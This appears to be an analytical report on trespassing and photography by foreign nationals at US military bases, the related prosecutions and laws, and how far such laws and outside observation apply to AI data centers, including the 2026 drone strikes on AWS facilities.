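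Some people enter military sites because they like aircraft or want attention online, not because they are lost or a government sent them. China has the same problem at home. *China's MSS discloses typical cases involving individuals using classified military sites* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, describes cases that China's Ministry of State Security made public that September. One man photographed military aircraft from a high-rise over two days and posted photos of an unreleased model on social media. He said he was curious and wanted to show off. Another picked a lock and climbed a wall to get into a restricted area. The ministry wants to frighten people away from such sites, so it may have chosen dramatic cases. Still, they suggest that even a deliberate break-in with a camera can happen without a foreign sponsor.

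The theory has some support outside the count. In 2019 the United States expelled two Chinese diplomats on suspicion of espionage after they drove with their wives onto a Virginia base where Navy SEALs train. As diplomats, they had a clear link to the Chinese state, though they may have taken a wrong turn. The officials' weaker claim, that China sent some of the visitors, is plausible, but there is no good public evidence that it sent most of them.

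### What one base's records contain

Pearl Harbor is the best place to test the theory, because the Navy released police records from the base. Lucas (2024), in *This Time It's China Targeting Pearl Harbor, Records Show*, counted at least 14 incidents since 2018 in which Chinese nationals tried to enter the base or appeared to be watching it. Lucas writes for a news outlet of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank whose investigators had requested the records. These are the incidents he describes in most detail:

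| Date | What police recorded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2018 | A driver ran a gate | Police chased and stopped the car, wrote a traffic ticket and escorted the driver off the base |
| July 19, 2019 | A camera drone hovered near a gate | The operator said he was studying photography and wanted to film boats; Navy investigators took the case and later closed it |
| March 14, 2023 | A visitor photographed the base | The visitor said the pictures were of two warship memorials; police found nothing sensitive, deleted them and escorted the visitor to a bus stop |
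| September 29, 2023 | A man and a woman filmed an entry checkpoint, left before police arrived and appeared at another entrance that afternoon | Police told every gate to look out for them |
| October 2, 2023 | A driver with no identification and little English tried to enter | He said he was meeting a friend to exchange items; the friend confirmed that they knew each other through an app used for a Chinese food business |
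| October 29, 2023 | A man and a woman filmed at a gate and tried to enter; they said they were in Hawaii for two days and had no hotel room | A Navy investigator came, and police released them after a little over an hour |

The October 2 case was almost certainly innocent, and so was another in which a food delivery worker tried the wrong entrance. The September 29 case fits the theory best, because the pair filmed the checkpoint and then went to a second one. But Pearl Harbor is one of Hawaii's main tourist sites, and people looking for the memorials could try more than one entrance. The Navy blacked out too much of the records to tell whether it was the same pair who came back a month later.

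Commentators have made these records sound worse than they are. Sean Bigley, a former security clearance lawyer, wrote for ClearanceJobs in 2024 that the October 29 visitors had used drones as well as cameras. Lucas's account of that incident mentions only video and photographs, and the drone he describes in detail belonged to the photography student in 2019. Bigley argued more broadly that one wrong turn is no cause for alarm but more than a hundred start to look like a pattern.

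### Why a count can't settle it

Whether a hundred incidents are a pattern depends on how many would have happened if nobody had sent anyone. Estimating that number requires a comparison group of similar people whom China would have had no reason to send.

In a hypothetical example, rangers at a park next to a missile range catch 200 trespassers in a year, 10 of whom are Chinese nationals. If Chinese nationals make up 5% of the park's visitors and trespass at the same rate as everyone else, the expected number is 10. If they make up only 1% of visitors, the expected number is 2, and the actual count is five times that. The count of 10 can't show whether Chinese nationals trespass unusually often unless someone also counts the other trespassers and the park's visitors.

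Even if Chinese visitors trespassed at five times the expected rate, that wouldn't prove that China had sent any of them. People who read little English miss warning signs more often, and tourists take more pictures than commuters do. Visitors from South Korea or Taiwan would be a fairer comparison than Americans, because they face some of the same language problems and go to many of the same attractions. A normal rate wouldn't rule out spying, since a few people on assignment could be hidden among many who were lost.

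Pentagon spokesman Brigadier General Pat Ryder said on September 5, 2023 that bases carry out more than 10,000 "controlled turnarounds" a day, in which guards send away people who aren't authorized to enter. He said none had so far indicated espionage, according to Glenn (2023). With 1,400 gates, 10,000 a day is about seven per gate, or more than 3.6 million a year in total. If only one in a thousand of those people were a Chinese national, there would be over 3,600 such turnarounds a year. The officials counted about 100 incidents over several years, so they were probably counting only those that someone already found suspicious, and they haven't said how they chose them.

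Ryder's statement is better evidence than an anonymous quotation because he made it on the record. But it covers people who turned around when guards told them to. The Pentagon put drivers who speed through a checkpoint in a separate category, and said that a small number of those cases warrant an investigation. The Pentagon also has a reason to play down failures at its own gates. The Chinese embassy's spokesman called the spying claims "malicious fabrications", but this is weak evidence because an embassy would deny such claims whether or not they were true.

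In May 2024 Admiral Daryl Caudle, who led US Fleet Forces Command, said the Navy alone was stopping foreign nationals at its gates two or three times a week. That is 100 to 150 a year, about as many as the Journal's officials had counted across the government in several years. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Bases are Ejecting Foreign Nationals 2-3 Times a Week* described them as people trying to gather national security secrets. But according to the Association of Defense Communities, Caudle said it was really hard to tell the motive, and that the visitors were Russian, Chinese and from "all these different nations". His figure therefore shouldn't be read as an update of the Journal's count, though it does show that Chinese nationals are not the only foreigners who turn up at bases without permission.

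Caudle also said such incidents were becoming more common. An increase could reflect more spying, but it could also reflect more reporting or more arrivals. Guards who have read about gate-crashers are likely to check more passports and write more reports. Bigley noted that the Border Patrol encountered more than 22,000 Chinese nationals at the southern border in the six months to March 2024, far more than a few years earlier, and he concluded that China was exploiting a weakness. But with more people arriving, more would take a wrong turn and end up at a military gate even if China had sent none of them. Loewenson (2024), in *Chinese national detained after breaking onto Marine base in California*, reported that a man whom Marines detained at Twentynine Palms that March, after he drove on past a gate where guards had told him to leave, was in the country illegally. His immigration status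 is little evidence of why he went to the base.

A private site can avoid the worst of this problem by logging everyone its guards turn away, whatever their nationality. A log of only the visitors who worried someone will have the same flaw as the government's count.

### What Congress asked for

On September 19, 2023, eleven Republican members of the Select Committee asked the Pentagon and the FBI for a classified briefing and for all documents from the base security reviews by October 6. The same day, two other Republican chairmen wrote to those agencies and the Department of Homeland Security, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Green, Pfluger Probe DHS, DOD, FBI Response to Chinese Foreign Nationals'* (2023). The chairmen stated as fact that the visitors report back to the Chinese Communist Party. On October 2, the Oversight Committee requested a staff briefing.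 Any answers appear to have stayed private, so the Pentagon's statements to reporters are the closest thing to a public reply.

Jason Crow, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said cases might be going unaddressed because most trespassing laws are state and local, and local authorities didn't know how to handle such cases. But federal law does cover some trespassing on bases. The U.S. Code section *Entering military, naval, or Coast Guard property* makes it a crime to enter an installation for a prohibited purpose, or to return after an officer has removed the person or ordered them to stay away. In October 2025, the maximum penalty was six months in prison.

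Several members of Congress have tried to toughen the law on trespassing at military bases. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the GATE CRASHERS Act in January 2025. It would make it a crime for anyone, foreign or American, to enter Defense Department property clearly marked as closed or restricted. The Senate sent the bill to committee the day it was introduced, and it had not moved by June 2026, according to Congress Docket's *GATE CRASHERS Act* (2025). A House version had also stalled.

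Supporters then tried to add the new crime to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Moolenaar, 2025) proposed this for fiscal 2026, and *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Arrington, 2026) proposed it again for fiscal 2027, which suggests that the first attempt failed. Arrington's version sets a maximum of 180 days in prison for a first offense, 3 years for a second and 10 years for a third. The steep increase is aimed at repeat offenders, who are the least likely to have taken a wrong turn.

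Arrington's proposal did not reach the House floor. The floor list in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* has two other amendments from him, one on foreign purchases of land near bases. The House adopted Representative Erin Houchin's amendment, which would have the Defense Department assess how well existing security frameworks and tools for AI data centers deal with foreign state espionage. The House passed the bill in July 2026, while the Senate's version was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

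A separate House bill from March 2025 would make people in the country illegally deportable if they try to enter a base. *Luttrell Introduces Bill to Strengthen Penalties for Illegal Aliens* (2025), from Rep. Luttrell's office, justified the bill partly with a case from Guam. In December 2024, authorities there caught seven Chinese nationals entering the island illegally around the time of a major missile defense test, at least four of them near a military installation. The timing is suspicious, but Guam is a small island with several large bases, so someone who lands there illegally has a fair chance of being near one.

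## Prosecutions for photographing defense sites

Criminal cases are more informative than counts of incidents because prosecutors have to set out what a person did, and a defendant who pleads guilty admits at least part of it. Eleven cases since 2018 resemble the gate-crasher and drone reports closely enough to compare. Nine of the 16 defendants in these cases pleaded guilty. Prosecutors did not prove in any of the cases that a foreign state had given instructions, and they have publicly alleged it in only one, that of the student Weiheng Zeng.

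### What prosecutors have to prove

Section 795 of the federal criminal code forbids photographing, sketching or mapping military installations or equipment that the President has designated as vital, unless the commanding officer first gives permission. The text, reproduced in TRAC's *Photographing and sketching defense installations*, also requires the photographer to submit the result promptly for censorship. Prosecutors don't have to show that the photographer worked for anyone, meant harm or shared the picture. The photographer doesn't have to be on the base either, so prosecutors could charge Qilin Wu for pictures he took from outside the fence at Whiteman.

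Section 796 of the U.S. Code's Title 18, *Use of aircraft for photographing defense installations*, covers pictures taken from aircraft or "any contrivance used, or designed for navigation or flight". Congress first passed the ban in 1938, long before camera drones, but the wording includes them.

A drone pilot can also commit a crime without taking any pictures. The U.S. Code section *Violation of national defense airspace* applies to anyone who knowingly or willfully breaks a flight restriction the FAA has imposed for national defense. Courts usually take "willfully" to mean that the person knew the conduct was illegal and "knowingly" to mean only that the person knew the facts, so ignorance of the rule may not be a complete defense.

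| Offense | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing defense installations (18 U.S.C. 795) | Made an image of a designated military installation or equipment without permission | 1 year |
| Doing so from an aircraft (18 U.S.C. 796) | Used an aircraft, or let someone use it, to make such an image | 1 year |
| Publishing the images (18 U.S.C. 797) | Published, sold or gave away such an image without permission or a censor's mark | 1 year |
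| Violating national defense airspace (49 U.S.C. 46307) | Knowingly or willfully broke the flight restriction | 1 year, or 5 for a repeat offense since December 2025 |
| False statements (18 U.S.C. 1001) | Knowingly and willfully told a federal officer a lie that mattered to the officer's work | 5 years in most cases |
| Destroying records (18 U.S.C. 1519) | Destroyed or falsified a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation | 20 years |
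| Acting as a foreign government's agent (18 U.S.C. 951) | Acted in the US under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the Attorney General | 10 years |

Someone who lies about a photograph or deletes it can therefore face a much longer sentence than someone who only takes it.

Headlines sometimes describe a conviction for taking pictures as a conviction under espionage law, because sections 795 and 796 are in a chapter of the code called "Espionage and Censorship". This can mislead readers, since what most people think of as spying is covered by section 794, which prohibits giving defense information to a foreign government. The maximum sentence under that section is life in prison or, in some cases, death. None of the 16 defendants was charged under it.

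"National defense airspace" also includes the air over large stadiums during major games, and two men have been charged over drone flights near sporting events without any suggestion that they were spying. The Justice Department charged Junwei Guo, 27, over a flight near a professional football game in California in November 2025. The defendant in the Justice Department's *Boston Man Charged with Violating National Defense Airspace* had flown a drone near the finish line of the Boston Marathon. He agreed to pay a $5,000 fine and give up his drone in return for a deferred prosecution.

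### What the 1950 order protects

President Truman's *Executive Order 10104* (Office of the Federal Register, 1950) specifies which military installations, equipment and official documents count as vital. An installation must both be classified or marked as top secret, secret, confidential or restricted by someone acting on the authority of the President or a military secretary, and lie in one of several kinds of place, such as a base, a test range or a naval harbor closed to foreign ships. Classified equipment is protected anywhere, as long as the armed forces own it or someone is developing, making or delivering it for them.

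A person at a fence usually can't tell which hangars or aircraft have a designation, and section 795 makes no exception for pictures taken from a public road. Plane spotters take such pictures all the time, so in effect investigators decide which photographers to pursue. Brading's *Inside AFOSI’s response to emerging threats in the homeland* quotes an official at the Air Force Office of Special Investigations who acknowledged "a real gray zone" between an enthusiast and someone deliberately collecting intelligence. Prosecutions seem to be rare. TRAC, a Syracuse University project that compiles federal enforcement records, lists one under section 795 in January 2026, the month prosecutors charged Wu.

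### The eleven cases

The defendants are Chinese nationals unless the table gives another nationality.

| Defendant | Conduct | Charges | Outcome | Evidence of tasking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao Qianli | Walked around a fence onto a naval base in Key West, Florida, in September 2018 and took pictures | Section 795 | Guilty plea; one year | None made public |
| Lyuyou Liao | Walked around a fence onto the same base in December 2019 and took pictures | Section 795 | Guilty plea; prison | None made public |
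| Yuhao Wang and Jielun Zhang | Drove past a guard at the same base in January 2020 and took pictures | Section 795 | Guilty pleas; 9 months (Wang) and 12 months (Zhang) | None made public |
| Five University of Michigan students | Visited Camp Grayling at night in August 2023; allegedly lied about it and deleted pictures | False statements, conspiracy, destroying records | Charged in October 2024, after leaving the US | None alleged |
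| Fengyun Shi | Flew a drone over Virginia shipyards in January 2024 | Sections 795 and 796 | Guilty plea to two misdemeanors; six months | Investigators found no link to the Chinese government |
| Yinpiao Zhou | Flew a drone over Vandenberg in November 2024 | Airspace offense, unregistered drone | Guilty plea to the airspace offense; four months, already served | None made public |
| Xiao Guang Pan (Canadian) | Flew a drone around Cape Canaveral in January 2025 | Section 796, three counts | Guilty plea; 12 months' probation and a deportation order | None made public |
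| Qilin Wu | Photographed Whiteman from outside in December 2025, after a warning | Section 795 | Guilty plea; six months | None made public |
| Michal Rokita (Polish) | Photographed two test ranges in Nevada and shared the images | Sections 795 and 797 | Guilty plea; time served | None; the images were for an online audience |
| Weiheng Zeng | Allegedly photographed FedEx facilities at two airports in 2025 and 2026 | False statements | Charged in August 2026 | Alleged instructions and payment from a Chinese contact |
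| Xiaodong He | Allegedly flew a drone near NASA launch pads in July 2026 | Two federal crimes over the flight | Charged in September 2026 | None alleged |

### What the defendants admitted

Every one of these cases that has ended has ended in a guilty plea, so no jury has weighed the evidence in any of them. A defendant who pleads guilty under section 795 admits to photographing something protected without permission. The plea doesn't establish why the defendant took the picture, and the most suspicious-sounding details often come from investigators or reporters.

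#### Key West

The three Key West cases took place within about 15 months. Zhao, a 20-year-old student, walked around the end of a security fence at the shoreline, photographed antennas and other government property, and said he was a lost tourist. The press reported that his phone and camera held no pictures of the town's attractions, and that investigators found parts of a Chinese police uniform in his hotel room. Liao went around a fence at the same annex the following year, although bystanders warned him that the area was restricted. He said he wanted to photograph the sunrise. Nine days later, a guard at a different entrance told Wang and Zhang to turn around, but they drove in.

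Someone could have sent both Zhao and Liao to look at the same antennas. But the annex is next to a popular state park with a beach, and the fence ends at the water, so people can easily walk around it. It would be as odd for a spy to bring the uniform as for a tourist, since a spy would have good reason not to.

#### Camp Grayling

A National Guard sergeant major found the five Michigan students near military vehicles around midnight, and they left when he told them to. The FBI's *Criminal Complaint* (2024) lists offenses between December 2023 and March 2024, months after the visit, and includes no count for photography. Investigators allege that one student told border officers the group had gone north to see shooting stars, and that the students later messaged each other about matching their stories and deleting their pictures. Investigators also say a hard drive held two pictures of military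 vehicles from that night.

The students may well have seen shooting stars, because they were there around August 12 and 13, when the Perseid meteor shower peaks. Deleting the pictures looks suspicious, but a frightened student with two photos of army trucks might also delete them. The students had left the country by the time the charges became public, and no court has tested the allegations.

#### The drone pilots

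Shi, a graduate student at the University of Minnesota, lost his drone in a tree near Newport News Shipbuilding, which builds aircraft carriers and submarines. A resident photographed him and called the police, and he left without the drone. The FBI recovered pictures of Navy ships from it.

Four security officers looking for Zhou's drone asked him and another man whether they had seen one. Zhou had hidden it under his jacket, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese citizen allegedly photographed Vandenberg base with drone* (2024). The headline quotes him calling the flight "probably not a good idea". His phone showed a search for the base's drone rules, according to the Justice Department's *Northern California Man Arrested for Allegedly Flying Drone Over and Photographing Vandenberg*, and agents arrested him at an airport before he could board a flight to China. This is good evidence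 that he knew he shouldn't have flown there, but it reveals little about why he did. Brading reported that agents later found aerial photographs of places in both the United States and China on his devices, which would fit a hobby at least as well as a spying assignment.

Zhou allegedly photographed the base, but prosecutors didn't charge him under section 796. The airspace charge was simpler because it didn't require proof that anything in the pictures was designated under the 1950 order. Prosecutors did charge Pan under section 796, for flights on three days, according to the Justice Department's *Canadian Citizen Charged With Aerial Photography Of Defense Installation*. Florida Media Now reported that his pictures included security checkpoints. DroneXL (2025) reported that he was sentenced to probation and deportation.

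The September 2026 case looks most like ordinary tourism. Police found Xiaodong He flying a drone from a public beach near the Kennedy Space Center, with three family members. The flight lasted 12 minutes and 24 seconds, reached 231 feet and came within 1.56 miles of a launch pad, according to an affidavit quoted by Welborn (2026) in *Chinese Tourist Faces Federal Charges After Drone Flight Near NASA Launch Pads*. The drone's four videos showed two launch pads as well as the ocean, the beach and a lagoon. One relative said they were on vacation and wanted to film the scenery. Prosecutors say he ignored the flight restrictions, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Chinese tourist charged after allegedly flying drone in restricted airspace* (2026), but he says he didn't know the flight was illegal.

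#### Wu and Rokita

Officials have given inconsistent accounts of what Wu photographed. Before his plea, a senior Air Force investigator told Brading that Wu "wasn't photographing the aircraft" and had focused on the perimeter and infrastructure. But the Justice Department reported that Wu had admitted to filming the B-2 bomber as well, and the plea is the better source. The discrepancy matters because someone who photographed only the perimeter and infrastructure would be hard to mistake for a plane spotter.

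Wu also admitted to photographing bases in Florida and Virginia, according to Brading. He may have been following a plan to collect intelligence, or he may have been an enthusiast on a road trip. He had entered the country illegally in 2023 and was awaiting a deportation hearing, so he took a large risk by returning to a base where a patrol had questioned him the day before. Taking that risk would be strange for a trained agent and unwise for a hobbyist.

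Rokita, a Polish national, traveled to the United States intending to photograph military sites, according to court documents described in Brading's *Polish national sentenced after photographing sensitive military sites*. From April 7 to 14 he collected images at the Nevada Test and Training Range and the Tonopah Test Range. That week he gave photographs, video and audio to an American who would distribute them online, and on April 11 the two discussed his "recent recon mission" on a livestream. Unlike many gate-crashers, who only appear to be doing reconnaissance, Rokita did it deliberately. He planned the trip, observed the sites for several days and had a recipient for the material, but his reconnaissance had no apparent connection to a government. If a Chinese national had done the same things and kept quiet about them, many officials would probably have assumed that he was working for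 the Chinese state.

### The evidence on tasking

Zeng's case is the only one with instructions described in the public record. In April 2026 someone entered a FedEx employee parking lot at Chicago's O'Hare airport, climbed onto a forklift to take pictures and tried to get into a truck, according to *A Student Said He Was a Hobby Plane Spotter* (Cox, 2026). Investigators traced the person's minivan to Zeng. When he next tried to enter the United States, in August, he told border officers first that his aircraft pictures were for a flight-tracking website, then that they were a hobby. Cooper reported that the officers interviewed him three times and that his story kept changing.

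Zeng eventually said that a contact had approached him about 18 months earlier through a plane-spotting website, which the FBI later found did not appear to exist. The contact sent him a picture of an official-looking badge and told him to destroy the SIM cards they used, delete their chats and never take his Huawei phone into the United States. Zeng said he had turned down requests to photograph airports in Orlando, Las Vegas and Los Angeles and had accepted two assignments. He earned about $500 in all, enough for 17 to 25 pictures at $20 to $30 each. The contact was not very satisfied with the pictures.

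If this account is true, it has nearly all the elements of intelligence tasking, including targets, payment, secrecy and a cover story. But most of it comes from an FBI agent's retelling of what Zeng said after he had already given other explanations. Nobody has publicly identified the contact, and a badge in a photograph is easy to fake. One of the pictures showed a United Airlines plane with a rare temporary paint job, which any plane spotter might want. An interest in the inside of a FedEx building is much harder to explain as a hobby, and so is the advice about phones. Bank records of the payments, which he allegedly received in yuan, would be stronger evidence than anything he told the officers.

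In most of the other cases, investigators examined a phone, a camera or a drone and did not announce finding a handler, payment or list of targets. This is some evidence that nobody directed the defendants, since investigators had good reason to look for a link and to publicize one. But an agent who followed the instructions Zeng described would also have no such evidence on their phone. The government may also hold intercepted messages that it prefers not to reveal in a case where the maximum sentence is one year.

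Prosecutors can prove tasking when they have records of messages and payments. In August 2025 a jury convicted Jinchao Wei, an American sailor, of espionage for sending photographs and manuals to a Chinese intelligence officer, who had paid him more than $12,000. But Wei was an insider who corresponded with the officer for well over a year. Someone who visits a base once and takes a few pictures would leave far less evidence.

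Some officials are more confident than the public evidence supports. Colonel David Bethel, an Air Force investigations commander, told Brading that incidents like Wu's look more like "a pattern of adversary actions" than isolated events. Bethel may know of classified evidence, but he has not publicly cited any that connects Wu to a government.

### Why light sentences don't settle the question

Most sentences in these cases are short, and people draw opposite conclusions from them. Some think the defendants were tourists, students and hobbyists who broke a rule but did nothing serious, and that the courts sentenced them accordingly. Others think some of the defendants were collecting intelligence for a government, but prosecutors couldn't prove it and settled for an offense they could prove.

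Wu would plead guilty to one misdemeanor and face deportation whether he was a careless enthusiast or was working for a foreign intelligence service and had left no messages behind. The one-year maximum makes the outcomes even more alike, because a judge who privately suspects espionage can't exceed it on a single count. The sentence is therefore almost useless as evidence of who, if anyone, sent the defendant.

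The government also has practical reasons to accept a quick plea. A plea gets the person out of the country and avoids a trial in which the government might have to explain why a building is secret or how investigators learned about a contact. A senior official told Brading that identifying suspicious activity is often easier than doing the legal work required to bring a case.

The differences between the sentences are also weak evidence of tasking. Zhao, Wang and Zhang, who had gone onto a base, got between nine months and a year. Pan took nearly 2,000 pictures and got probation, while Wu got six months after investigators found 18 pictures. Entering the base and ignoring a warning may have affected the sentences more than the number of pictures did, but there are too few cases, with different judges, to establish that. Zhao's judge gave him the full year even though prosecutors had asked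 for nine months, so a severe sentence doesn't show that anyone proved espionage.

Charging a photographer with acting as a foreign government's agent would be more informative, because prosecutors would have to prove the direction or control that is missing from these cases. Even in Zeng's case, they have so far charged only the alleged lies.

### Why an ordinary data center falls outside these laws

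The photography statutes can apply to privately owned sites. Shi went to prison for photographing at Newport News Shipbuilding, which belongs to a company. Warships under construction clearly fall under the 1950 order, whose text from the Office of the Federal Register includes classified military installations and equipment inside "any commercial establishment" that develops or makes classified arms, ships or other equipment for the armed forces.

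The order doesn't cover a data center that trains a company's AI models or rents computing power to businesses. Its chips may be worth billions of dollars and be of great interest to a foreign government, but they aren't classified military equipment. Selling ordinary cloud services to the Defense Department wouldn't change that. It is less clear how the order applies to a hall with classified military servers. The order could protect the servers, but a picture of the outside of the building doesn't obviously show them, and no prosecution seems to have tested the point.

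The Air Force has offered land on several of its bases to companies that want to build AI data centers. The trespass laws that apply to a base would also protect a data center built there, and the base's airspace restrictions might too, but a private data center would not automatically become a designated military installation.

None of the bills that followed the gate-crasher reports would close this gap. The GATE CRASHERS Act and the similar amendments to the defense bill cover entry onto Defense Department property, and the House amendment on AI data centers only calls for an assessment of security frameworks. A new presidential order couldn't easily close it either, because Section 795 lets the President designate "military and naval installations or equipment". Protecting ordinary commercial data centers would probably need an act of Congress, and a broad ban on photographing commercial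 buildings from public streets would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

In the Zeng case, the FedEx buildings he allegedly photographed are private and commercial, like a data center. The only federal charge against him concerns what he later told officers at the border. If he had told the truth, prosecutors would have needed some other offense to charge.

The foreign-agent offense applies whatever the person photographs, so someone paid by a foreign official to photograph a data center could be committing a crime even if each picture was legal to take. But prosecutors must prove that the official assigned the work, which is the hardest part to prove.

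Trade secret law may sometimes help. In *E. I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court let the chemical company DuPont sue two photographers who had photographed an unfinished plant in Texas from the air for a client they wouldn't name. The plant had no roof yet, so the pictures could have revealed a secret process. A data center operator could make a similar argument about a half-built hall, but not about equipment that anyone can see from the road.

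Some states go further than federal law. Texas makes it an offense to use a drone to capture images of private property with the intent to conduct surveillance, and a federal appeals court upheld that law in 2023 after press photographers challenged it. The law has many exceptions and does not cover a person taking photographs with a long lens from a public road.

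## What an observer can learn about an AI data center from outside

Photographing a commercial data center is usually legal, so its operator has to decide what is worth hiding. Permits and satellite images already show a campus's size and rough computing capacity. Guard routines, deliveries and close detail of the equipment are visible mainly from a low drone or the fence. Model weights and software aren't visible from outside. Guard routines and deliveries are most worth hiding, because they would help an intruder and are hard to learn without a drone or a view from the fence.

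### What permits and satellites already show

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes an open database of large AI data centers. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the database as a resource for the public, researchers, policymakers and investors. The group estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%.

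Permits often contain more information than pictures do. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that data centers normally need an air quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. The permit documents list the generators and their capacity, and the applications often include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Many local governments put these files online. The files can describe buildings that don't exist yet, though companies sometimes change their plans.

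Satellite images show what a company has built. Free images are too coarse to show detail, but they are updated often enough to date when the land was cleared and the roofs went up. The sharpest commercial images show individual cooling units and their fans. Almost all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so an analyst can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, and then the number of chips from the power.

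Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one building on Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, and calculated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to about 212 megawatts. For the whole campus, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 megawatts of computing power, enough for the equivalent of 199,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a cost of $9 billion. The page also lists four likely types of Google chip and projects the site's capacity in 2028.

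Most estimates are less exact than that. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's prediction. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. But the group had tuned the model partly on those figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. A more cautious analysis found that 80% of power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Omaha, that means roughly 170 to 330 megawatts.

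The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a data center model that relies partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A foreign government could buy such research or use its own satellites.

### How much a drone would add

Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to help establish when a data center has started running and exactly what cooling and power equipment it has.

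The type of cooling equipment can greatly change an estimate of a data center's power. The group's model first gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. A close view from the side might have prevented the mistake, but the analysts could tell without one that the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size.

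A drone could add more information at buildings whose cooling is hard to see from above. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

A drone is a poor way to find an unknown site, because someone has to know about a site before sending a drone there. Its footage can't show which AI company rents the chips, which is often secret. Its footage also can't show the chips through a roof, so analysts usually infer the chip type from what the owner was buying when the hall opened.

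The chip type matters about as much as the power estimate. Epoch AI usually assumes that the computing equipment in a data center, including servers and network, uses 1.74 watts in total for every watt the AI chips use. A hall with 100 megawatts for computing equipment would then have room for about 57,000 chips if each uses 1,000 watts, or about 82,000 if each uses 700 watts. A label on a delivery crate could identify the chip type better than hours of video of the roof.

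Flying a drone over one campus therefore seems a poor use of effort for a government trying to estimate a rival's total computing capacity. Some of the errors in estimates for individual sites cancel out when an analyst adds up many sites. If a foreign state did send a drone, it would more likely want to learn how to get in or what to damage.

Drones and people at the fence are better than satellites at showing how a site works from hour to hour. A satellite photographs a site as it passes over, while someone parked by the road can watch a gate all afternoon and learn when guards change shifts, which entrance contractors use and how long a patrol takes to answer an alarm.

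Before a data center's walls and roof go up, a drone can film cable routes and the arrangement of rooms, which the finished building will hide. Those pictures may stay useful for years, so guarding against observation is less effective if the operator starts only when the data center opens.

### What stays out of sight

Computer security and controls on who enters the data halls are the main protections for model weights, software and customers' data. But observation from outside can still help a thief choose a person to approach.

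In a federal case from November 2026, a grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian national, for conspiring to act as a foreign government's agent, Miller reported in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*. Prosecutors allege that contacts on the messaging app Telegram sent him to a coffee shop near a company's office in Palo Alto, California, to identify employees and photograph their laptops. The contacts also allegedly told him where to place his own laptop so that they could reach the company's networks.

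The company is a technology and defense firm, not a data center, and no court has tested the allegations. If they are true, the people who sent D'iu were interested in the staff, and a taller perimeter fence would not have helped.

### Who is known to have filmed data centers

No one appears to have publicly linked a drone flight over a data center, or a trespasser at one, to a foreign state, either in the United States or abroad. Uptime Institute says members of its network have raised some concerns about drones. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that foreign reconnaissance of data centers is rare, because guards without detection equipment can easily miss a small drone, and a company that notices one has little reason to announce it.

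The best-documented drone flight is Floodlight's in Vineland. An ordinary satellite image could have shown the gas generators, but not which ones were running. State regulators imposed a $1.07 million fine over the unpermitted generators, according to *How a drone investigation uncovered pollution violations* (Simon, 2026).

People have other lawful reasons to film a campus. Neighbors and environmental groups may want to document smoke, drainage or tree clearing. Investors want to know whether a project is on schedule, and contractors film their progress. Operators also use drones for mapping, security patrols and temperature checks, according to Uptime Institute, so a drone over a campus may belong to the operator.

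Some police forces and intelligence offices watch critics of data centers. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a law enforcement document showing that police scan social media for posts against AI data centers. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* reports that a regional bulletin in Virginia warned that anti-government extremists might conduct surveillance around technology sites. Critics objected that the behavior listed as suspicious included photography and attending demonstrations, both common in lawful protest.

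Violence over data centers is a concern. Bloomberg Government reported that someone had shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who backed one. Repeated interest in shift changes or a locked side gate is much better evidence of a planned attack than photographing generators, which campaigners, reporters and analysts all do.

### Attacks on data centers

The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that AI data centers are becoming more attractive targets for sabotage and military attack as banks, hospitals and emergency services come to depend on them.

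In Iran's March 1 attack on Amazon Web Services (AWS), drones directly struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. AWS said the strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and that fire suppression caused water damage in some cases (Chan 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). Tom's Hardware reported that two of the Emirates region's three availability zones, groups of data centers meant to fail independently, went offline (*Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Kahn reported outages in banking and payments (2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

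The strikes on Amazon's data centers are much easier to attribute than the drone flights over American bases. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

For most customers the disruption was local and limited, as first reported, and they recovered by moving to other regions. But in September AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirates zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline.

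The evidence for later strikes in the Gulf is weaker:

- In April, the Financial Times cited one person familiar with the situation who said an Iranian strike had damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain again. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but didn't name the company, according to Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*.
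- Iran also said it had attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai. The city's media office called this "fake news", then acknowledged a day later that authorities had responded to an incident, according to W.Media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*.

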